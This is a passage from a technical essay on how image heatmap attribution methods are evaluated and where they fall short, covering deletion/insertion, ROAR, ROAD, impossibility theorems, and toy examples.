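The other family of tests leaves the network alone and changes the image. It includes the deletion and insertion tests that Sun and colleagues used to compare rankings of image regions. Applied to single pixels, deletion removes them from the most to the least important, and insertion restores them to a blank image in the same order. The class probability after each step forms a curve. With f for that probability and N for the number of pixels, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give the usual summaries as

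deletion = (1/N) Σ f(image without its top k pixels), for k = 1 to N

insertion = (1/N) Σ f(blank image with only the top k pixels restored), for k = 1 to N

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Both scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, so they can't show whether one pixel deserved twice as much credit as another.

The three-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃), shows how much depends on the details. These are the results for the image (1, 1, 0), using its score in place of a probability:

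| Order of pixels | Deletion, black fill | Insertion, black fill | Deletion, white fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

In this example, an integrated gradients ranking gets the best deletion score when its reference colour matches the fill. The best ranking starts with the two stroke pixels when the fill is black, and with the third pixel when it is white.

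Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results. With the same black fill, the order 1, 3, 2 ties for best on insertion and for worst on deletion. One stroke pixel is enough to raise the score, so a map does well on insertion if it ranks either stroke pixel early. It does well on deletion only if it ranks both early, because the score doesn't fall until both are removed.

When parts of a real photograph are removed, the score may also fall because of the holes themselves rather than the loss of what was there, as with LIME's masked copies.

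Schinagl and colleagues trained a network directly to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. The network ranks regions on grids of varying size instead of single pixels, partly to keep it from raising its scores through pixel-level artefacts. If a method can raise its scores this way, the scores measure something besides faithfulness. They are also not an independent check on a method trained to optimise them.

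### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the network never having trained on images with blanked pixels. When they blanked a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels blanked reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

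Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered data set, five times over.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

The new network was trained on images with holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar input. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones can't replace.

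Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 versions of gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on ImageNet and on photographs of birds and food. On all three data sets, the three basic methods did worse than removing pixels at random, at every level of removal, and no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave far better results than random removal, but the researchers could not fully explain why.

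Later experiments ranked Grad-CAM near the top on ROAR. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), it did well, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), on CIFAR-10's small photographs, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP ranked them. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference vanished when the researchers smoothed their maps. Smoothing adds no information about the network, but it makes ROAR remove whole areas instead of scattered pixels, and a new network can't guess a missing area from its neighbours as easily. Part of Grad-CAM's success on ROAR therefore probably comes from its coarse grid.

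Retraining also creates a new source of error. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Suppose a method always highlights the left side of cat photographs and the right side of dog photographs. After removal, a new network could tell cats from dogs by the hole's position, even with the animal gone. Its accuracy would stay high, and ROAR would wrongly count the removed pixels as unimportant. This may be one reason why basic methods do worse than choosing pixels at random, because holes along an object's edges can preserve its outline, while random holes reveal nothing about the picture.

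ROAR also shares a more basic weakness with Shah and colleagues' test of gradient maps, because the new network may not use the same pixels as the original. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies entirely on a hospital's marker, so a correct map highlights the marker. If we remove the marker from every image and retrain, the new network may learn to use the lungs and do just as well, and ROAR would give the correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover cases where accuracy holds up. They acknowledge that one redundant feature can hide the effect of removing another, and expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

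ROAD (remove and debias) tests the original network without retraining it. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed areas hard to see. Poolpol and colleagues describe it as an attempt to keep the altered images close to what the network saw in training. ROAD also needs much less computation than ROAR, which retrains the network. The studies with CIFAR-10 and network pruning both left ImageNet out of their ROAR tests because of the computation needed to train so many networks.

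| Test | Confusion it removes | Confusion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | None about the network, since they test the one the map explains | The score may fall because of the holes |
| ROAR | The network is used to the holes | It is a new network, and the positions of the holes may reveal the class |
| ROAD | The holes are less conspicuous, and the network is the original one | The fill may restore what the test meant to remove |

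ROAD's remaining weakness is how it fills in removed pixels. If we remove the first stroke pixel in the toy image and fill it from its bright neighbour, the pixel comes back almost unchanged. If we remove a large region, the fill is a smooth blur, which may be unfamiliar to the network.

### Four ways to hide a patch

A study of breast MRI shows how much the method of removing patches can matter. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven kinds of heatmap on a vision transformer that classifies scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They removed patches from 116 test cases in four ways. Two filled the patches with black or white, using values far outside the range of any scan. The third used the scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, left the patches out of the transformer's attention calculation, so it needed no fill.

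These are the areas under the deletion curve for random removal and four of the methods. A lower area is better. Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout both weight the network's attention by gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
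| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, Grad-CAM scores 0.347, barely different from the 0.355 for random removal. With attention masking, the scores are 0.336 and 0.512. The gap widened mostly because the score for random removal rose. Black patches disturbed the network so much that it lost confidence wherever they were, so a good map could do little better than random removal.

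In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places under all four procedures for removing patches, and only their order changed. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. The choice of fill mattered much more for whether the methods seemed to work at all, and someone who had used only the black fill could have concluded that none of these maps reflects the model.

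Poolpol and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from producing a separate map for each class. Raw attention from the last layer, which is the same for every class, scored 0.407 with attention masking. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its score from 0.336 to 0.475. They regard this as a reason to compare class-specific and class-independent methods separately. For a user who wants to know why the network labelled an image "malignant", however, a map specific to that class is an advantage, not a distortion of the test.

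The comparison covered one task and one architecture, and the network was right in only 57% of cases. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map can be faithful to a mediocre classifier, but the results may not carry over to stronger models.

### Different tests, different winners

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, CVPR workshop, 2026) compared 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), using ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. On average across six measures, SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet but last on the transformer. Grad-CAM ranked first on the transformer, and occlusion ranked first on CLIP.

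The scores behind the averages are more informative. These are some of the results for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sensitivity to noise in the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.773 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
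| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.477 |
| Integrated gradients in random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.374 |

Grad-CAM scored best of the 11 methods on insertion and worst on deletion. The method in the last row, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, beat Grad-CAM on deletion by a wide margin. A likely reason is that deleting its scattered pixels fills the image with speckle, which disrupts a network more than one missing patch does. If so, the deletion scores here depend more on how the deleted pixels are arranged than on how important they are to the model.

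The overall ranks are less trustworthy than the individual scores. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM's average rank for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in the main text but 4.50 in the supplement. Two of the six measures, one based on the network's confidence and the other on whether it classifies the image correctly, also have identical values in every row, so the average probably counts one measure twice. For two of the medical data sets, according to the supplement, the ResNet assigned nearly every image to a single class. The general finding that the best method varies with the network and the measure doesn't depend on these details.

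Stability also probably doesn't belong in the same average as faithfulness. An edge filter gives nearly the same picture when the image changes slightly, yet it doesn't use the network at all. And a change in the map may be correct if the prediction has changed too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compare two maps only when the prediction stayed the same. But Sarpong and Commey report that people can tamper with maps almost at will while the prediction stays practically the same.

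Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as the plain gradient and integrated gradients do for the toy image. Disagreement becomes a problem when someone runs several methods and keeps the map that best fits what they already believe. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their maps reflect the model. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients agree on the toy image, but all three credit only the stroke when black stands for "nothing there" and give the stroke no credit when white does.

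## What attribution scores reveal about model behaviour

Even an attribution calculated without error may leave open how the model would react to a change in the image. Take two models that each have a single feature, x, with 0 as the reference and 1 as the input:

- Model A has the score x.
- Model B's score climbs in a straight line from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 1.

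Models A and B each have one feature, x, and both score 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. A complete method must attribute the whole difference to x, so integrated gradients and SHAP both give x an attribution of 1 in either model. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises A's score to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8.

Models can also behave identically near the input and get different attributions. Model C's score is x when x is above 0.5 and 3 − 5x when x is below 0.5. It matches model A near the input but scores 3 at the reference, so its attribution is −2.

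Attributions for the three-pixel classifier can be misread in a similar way. With a black reference, the image (1, 1, 0) has the attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the gradient there is (0, 0, −0.5). Dimming the first pixel a little would therefore not lower the score, while brightening the third would. A reader who saw only the attribution might infer that dimming the first pixel would lower the score and that the third pixel doesn't matter.

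*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes researchers studying clinical trials who made the second kind of inference. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. But a Shapley value is an average, so large positive and negative effects can cancel out. For example, if a score is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise, both regions have a Shapley value of zero, but hiding either one in the full image raises the score from 0 to 1.

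### No guarantee of beating a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such failures are possible for every complete and linear method. They treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test. The reader picks a feature and a small range around its current value, and has two hypotheses about the score within that range, for example that it rises with the feature or that it falls. The reader sees only the attribution and chooses a hypothesis by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule:

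- Specificity is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, for whichever model makes this probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the same for the second hypothesis.

A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. A rule that ignores the attribution and chooses the second hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

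specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

"Linear" here means only that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients satisfies this, and so does SHAP with independent draws for the hidden features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional draws but haven't proved one.

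The theorem assumes that the feature can move both up and down, and that the reference (or at least some references, if there are several) lies outside the range the reader asks about. A pixel that equals a single reference breaks the second assumption, but integrated gradients gives such a pixel a score of zero whatever the model does, so the reader still learns nothing about the model from that score.

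The other assumption is that the possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the attribution does reveal the slope.

The proof constructs a pair of models like A and B. When the score is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity require each feature's attribution to equal its function's value at the input minus its value at the reference, regardless of the values in between. We can therefore choose any behaviour near the input, then draw a straight line from there to the value at the reference that gives the attribution we want. If we do this for one score that rises near the input and one that falls, we get two models with the same attribution. Any rule based on the attribution must then choose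 the second hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

This theorem concerns what a reader can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Later papers have misreported it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

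### When the gradient succeeds

The gradient at the input is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient always distinguishes a nearly flat score from one that changes noticeably. Complete and linear methods have no such guarantee, however small the change, because they depend on the score at a distant reference.

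In the proof, however, how small the change must be depends on the model. No single size works for all differentiable models, because a score can be flat at the input and spike right next to it.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that a user considers possible. Complexity is measured by how well the models in the set can fit random labels. For a linear model, the score and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the model may also contain a tiny, steep ripple, the gradient is no longer informative, because it may reflect only the ripple.

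Gradients become informative again if the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Günther and colleagues study tabular data, but they connect their result to the clearer gradients of robustly trained image networks. They suggest that developers vouch that a model is smooth, or supply explanations that hold throughout a neighbourhood instead of at one point.

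### How often the sign misleads

Worst cases could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed the average case for a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They found that at the input x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

With n = 2 and equally weighted references of −0.8 and 0.8, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 2.78. Their signs disagree when a is between these values, which happens about 31% of the time.

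This result requires the references to average zero, a condition that the proof uses but the proposition omits. With 0.8 as the only reference, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The sign can often mislead even in a simple family of models, but how often it does depends heavily on the reference.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images: handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. For images they sampled ten pixels, because testing every pixel would have taken too long. They moved each pixel to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side, which showed how the output really behaved, and asked whether the attribution could predict two things:

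- whether raising the pixel increased the output more than lowering it did
- whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel, with a variance above the 80th percentile of a comparison sample

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to chance.

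The failure of the gradient on images is surprising, because a change to one pixel is about as local as a question can be. Part of the reason may be that one pixel hardly affects the output. When the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes didn't move at all within the computer's precision. The test was also not quite of the methods as people use them. The SHAP software hid groups of pixels to save time, and the version of LIME fitted its linear model to noisy copies of the image instead of masked superpixels. The results are good evidence against reading anything into the colour of a single pixel, but weaker evidence about whole regions. (The theorem itself does extend to groups of features.)

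### Worst cases and other questions

The theorem's worst case may not arise in practice. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over every model in a large class, and training on photographs may never produce most of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this possibility open, but they point out that ordinary statistical tests have to meet the same worst-case standard.

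So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but attributions could still be reliable in practice. If scores usually rose steadily from the reference to the photograph, a positive attribution would usually mean that a further increase raises the score. But Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that the score in Inception V4 rose mostly near the black reference and then flattened, which is not encouraging. Günther and colleagues go further and call current explanations of single predictions meaningless without some assurance that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That seems too strong for a network whose training data and architecture are known, because this knowledge already excludes many functions, although nobody has shown that it excludes enough to make the explanations meaningful.

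The other reply is that users may be asking about larger changes. An attribution of 1 for model B correctly gives the change in score when x goes from 0 to 1, and the theorem doesn't cover a range that includes the reference. With many features, however, this defence holds for the total attribution but not necessarily for each feature's share. In the toy classifier, each stroke pixel has an attribution of 0.5, but turning just one of them black doesn't change the score.

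One could also give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. The paper starts with functions that are 1 inside a region of the input space and 0 outside it, assigns each an explanation, and adds these explanations together to explain more complicated models. The theorem does not apply to this approach, but methods without completeness can also fail, as the results on gradients show.

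Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, which is to decide on the question and then run the model on altered inputs. To find out whether a pixel affects the score, we can try n random changes to it and see whether any of them moves the score. Suppose that some change within a range of width δ would move the score by ε, and that the score never changes faster than L per unit. The score must then differ from its original value over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. The chance of hitting this stretch at least once is

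1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the pixel and a 1% change in the score, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that may act in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed. Each extra pixel multiplies that number by about 2.5, so 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs.

Covering every possible combination of changes is infeasible for a watermark of several hundred pixels. Someone who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears can paint over it and run the classifier once. The result still depends on what replaces the watermark, but it shows the effect of removing it more directly than a heatmap does.

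### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods all fit a linear model to the classifier around one input. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and what the linear model has to match on those inputs, so these two choices help identify what each method measures.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
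|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise of vanishing size | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a chosen size | Slope |
| C-LIME (LIME with noise instead of masks) | Noise of a chosen size | Score |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled down very slightly | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature masked at a time | Change in score |
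| LIME | Random masks, with more weight near the original | Score |
| Kernel SHAP | Random masks, with Shapley weights | Score |

Model B's slope is 4 on the first half of the integrated gradients path and −2 on the second. The attribution is the average of these slopes, 1. No other single number approximates the slope along the path with a smaller squared error, but it is still off by 3 on both halves.

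Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate on one set of altered inputs, there is always another set on which its error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. This explains much of the disagreement between methods, and why different tests of heatmaps favour different methods. In their experiments on tabular data, the methods in the table's last five rows were best at finding unimportant features when the test replaced features with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad were best when it added noise. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more serious, because it shows that a complete and linear attribution can mislead even in the neighbourhood the user asks about.

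To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should return that model's weights. Gradients and SmoothGrad do this, whereas integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and occlusion return each weight times the feature's value. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradients, SmoothGrad, or integrated gradients without the final multiplication. But this criterion assumes that users want to know how sensitive the model is to each feature. Someone who asks how much each investment added to a total, for example, needs the weight times the value.

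The scheme doesn't cover Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, so users can't say for which altered inputs these methods' scores are supposed to predict the model's output. The methods may still be useful.

### Correlated features and retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) presents a theorem about a different inference, from one trained model to others like it. Caraker and colleagues consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a data set. They want a ranking to be faithful (it agrees with the model's own attributions), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it places one feature of every pair above the other). This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the requirement that attributions add up.

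They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if retraining can reverse the order of two features. The proof is short. Suppose one trained model relies more on the first feature and another relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking is wrong for one of them.

Correlated features make such reversals likely. If two pixels are always equal in the training images, a network that uses only the first makes the same predictions on those images as one that uses only the second, but their attributions rank the two pixels in opposite orders. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually nearly equal, so the theorem probably does apply to fine-grained rankings of pixels by overall importance.

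However, Caraker and colleagues' argument that reversals are inevitable doesn't apply to convolutional networks. The argument requires that the two features are interchangeable in the data, and that swapping them in any model gives another model of the same kind. Neighbouring pixels aren't quite interchangeable, because each has different neighbours. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so swapping just two of its input pixels generally produces a function that no such network computes.

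Their closest evidence comes from 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten zeros and ones, which they classified with boosted decision trees. The order of importance was unstable for 572 of the 2,016 pairs of pixels. Correlation alone wasn't enough to cause instability. A loan dataset had three pairs of correlated features but no reversals, and the features in each pair differed clearly in importance.

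*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that attributions vary significantly between models that differ only in random choices during training. Attributions summarised over image regions may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that correlations based on such regional attributions stayed stable when a ResNet-50 and an Inception V3 were trained with different random seeds. This is plausible because attribution that moves from one pixel to its neighbour usually stays in the same region.

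Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models and reporting near-equal features as tied. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features are useful for a task. It is less suited to explaining why one network labelled a particular scan "malignant", because the other networks had no part in that prediction. A single network's heatmap can be faithful to that network even if retraining would change it, but nobody should take its finer details as facts about the disease.

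### The choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace many of these problems to five choices that studies often leave unstated:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference the method compares the input with
- which path it follows from the reference to the input
- which altered inputs count as close to the original
- what quantity it passes back through the network, and by what rule

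Some methodological choices apply only to certain attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind a heatmap. They add that when two explanations conflict, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

That is true only while the question is vague. If the question is whether raising x above 1 would raise model B's score, the answer is no, and an attribution of 1 is a poor guide to that under any set of axioms. Disclosing the reference and path wouldn't help either, because a study using integrated gradients would report the same ones for models A and B. The study would also have to specify the input change whose effect it is meant to predict, and ideally make that change and report the new score.

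## Why pixels are not the causes people ask for

Suppose a heatmap showed exactly how the class score would respond to a change in each pixel. A radiologist who asks why a network predicted "pneumonia" would still want an answer such as "the cloudy patch in the left lung" or "the marker the hospital prints in the corner". A list of 50,176 numbers, one per pixel, may help someone guess that answer, but it doesn't contain it. There are several reasons for this, some more serious than others.

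### Where, but not what

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two heatmaps of one photograph of a dog, one meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps look essentially the same. Both mark the part of the picture that the network uses, but neither explains why that part resembles a husky or a flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which makes the map look more informative than it is.

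This example is partly an objection to particular methods. Grad-CAM highlighted the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat", so some maps do depend on the class. But even a map that does so gives only a location, and two classifiers can use the same location for different reasons. Take an image with two pixels and two possible scores:

- brightness: x₁ + x₂
- contrast: |x₁ − x₂|

For the image (1, 0), both scores are 1. With black as the reference, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all give the attributions (1, 0) for both classifiers. But the first pixel raises the brightness score because it is bright, and the contrast score because it differs from its neighbour. If we turn the second pixel white, the brightness score rises to 2 and the contrast score falls to 0.

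*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ambiguity in real networks. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but couldn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. Maps for other birds nearly always highlighted the head or upper body too. A network that estimated people's ages relied on the area around the eyes for a young child, an adult of about 30 and a person over 60. According to the paper's analysis of the network's internal features, it had responded to large irises in the child, to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the younger adult, and to wrinkles in the oldest person.

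Achtibat and colleagues regard a heatmap as several maps added together, one for each feature the network has detected, so evidence can cancel out. If the colour of a patch adds 2 to the score and its shape subtracts 2, the patch's total is zero, and a reader would conclude that the network ignored it.

A location can still be useful. *Cluster Paths* (2025) compares four attribution methods on four photographs of faces. The maps highlighted mostly hair in the two that the network classified correctly, and eyes, noses and mouths in the two it got wrong. Four photographs are very few, but a developer who saw this pattern more widely would know where to start looking for the fault. The maps wouldn't show what about those faces misled the network.

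### Why a husky, and not what?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions in two ways. A question may concern one class ("Why husky?") or compare two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It may also concern a narrow class or a broad group ("Why dog?"). The paper calls this second distinction granularity, meaning the breadth of the category, not the size of the regions in the heatmap.

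The same photograph needs a different map for each question. Suppose that two parts of a husky photograph add these amounts to three class scores:

| Part of the image | Husky | Shih-tzu | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of the kennel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary map for "husky" gives the floor a score of 3 and the eyes a score of 1. To explain "husky and not shih-tzu", we subtract the shih-tzu map from the husky map, which leaves 0 for the floor and 1 for the eyes. For "husky and not cat", we subtract the cat map instead, which leaves 3 for the floor and 0 for the eyes. Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear in the model, so their map of the difference between two class scores is always the difference between the two classes' maps.

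Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to such questions and tested them on four networks and three data sets. They blacked out the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and compared the probabilities of the competing classes. Iterated integrated attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, did best. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.1 on comparisons between two similar classes, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM, 15.9 for SHAP and 13.5 for integrated gradients.

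Scores were higher for questions about whole groups, at 46.2 for the best method. The researchers infer that broad categories are easier to explain than narrow ones. That may be true, but the gap between 25 and 46 isn't evidence for it, because they calculated the two kinds of score with different formulas.

Stating the alternative class could therefore prevent much of the confusion over what a heatmap means, and it's easy to do without giving up pixels. But the map for "husky and not shih-tzu" still marks only the eyes, so the reader has to guess whether their colour, shape or spacing made the difference.

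### Causes without a location

Some properties of a photograph belong to the whole image rather than to any part of it. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues concede that showing or hiding superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned images "retro".

Suppose the "retro" score is the share of the picture that has a sepia tint, and we cut the photograph into 60 superpixels of equal size. Hiding any one with a neutral grey lowers the score by 1/60, so each gets the same small attribution and the heatmap is flat. If LIME is limited to showing ten superpixels, the selection is arbitrary. If the classifier instead requires at least half the picture to be sepia, hiding a single superpixel has no effect.

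The flat map is correct, but a classifier that responded to blur or film grain across the whole picture could produce the same map. It would be more informative to remove only the tint from the whole photograph and see whether the label changes.

LIME could include this edit, because its features don't have to be regions. Ribeiro and colleagues separate the units of the explanation from the numbers that enter the classifier, so one unit could be a switch that turns the tint on and off. Sokol and Flach point out more generally that the choice of units determines which question an explanation answers. But somebody has to think of sepia before LIME can test it. A heatmap over regions doesn't require such a guess, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the classifier has learned.

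An absence is another cause without a location. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, consider a network that examines brain scans and answers "no tumour". A tumour could have appeared anywhere in the brain, so every part of the scan matters equally and there is no obvious way to rank the pixels.

Chockler and Halpern argue that pixels can still explain an answer of "no tumour". If doctors know the size of the smallest possible tumour, it is enough to show healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. If every tumour covered at least a 10-by-10 square, for example, one pixel in every 100 would do. This assumes that a single pixel can show that no tumour covers it, which is doubtful if the tumour is faint. Chockler and Halpern also say that a radiologist would point to the most suspicious areas and explain why they are harmless. A heatmap could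 show those areas but not why they are harmless.

Rare conditions create a further problem. In a typical population, almost every scan is free of tumours, so the answer is very likely to be "no tumour" for almost any value of any one pixel. If an explanation is whatever makes the answer very likely, then a single arbitrary pixel counts as one. Chockler and Halpern avoid this by considering only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring near-certainty.

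### A pixel on its own

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) questions whether attribution should start from pixels. A pixel depends on the pixels around it for its meaning, can change with brightness or contrast, and is far removed from an idea such as "labrador".

A simple edge detector shows the first two problems. Let its score be x₂ − x₁, the brightness of the right pixel minus that of the left one. With black as the reference, integrated gradients gives (−x₁, x₂):

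| Image | Score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.4 | (−0.1, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | −0.4 | (−0.9, 0.5) |
| (0.4, 0.8), the first image made brighter | 0.4 | (−0.4, 0.8) |

The right pixel is the bright side of an edge in the first image and the dark side in the second, but its attribution is 0.5 in both. The third image has the same edge and score as the first, but both pixels' attributions are different. The detector responds to a relation between the two pixels, and neither pixel's attribution describes that relation.

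Moving the image has a similar effect. If a dog shifts ten pixels to the left, the pixel that used to show its eye may now show its fur or the wall behind it. The network may give almost the same score, and the highlight should move with the dog. Someone looking at a single map sees the highlight on the eye either way, but the shift matters when someone averages the maps of many images to find out what a network generally relies on. Averaging could work for chest X-rays, where the lungs are always in roughly the same place, but not for holiday photographs of dogs.

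*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes asking whether a feature the network detected at a position, such as a floppy ear, was important, instead of whether the colour of a pixel was. This is closer to how people talk. But "floppy ear" is only an approximate label, because the network, GoogLeNet, had several floppy-ear detectors that seemed to differ in the ear's length, droopiness and surroundings.

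### Pixels that act together

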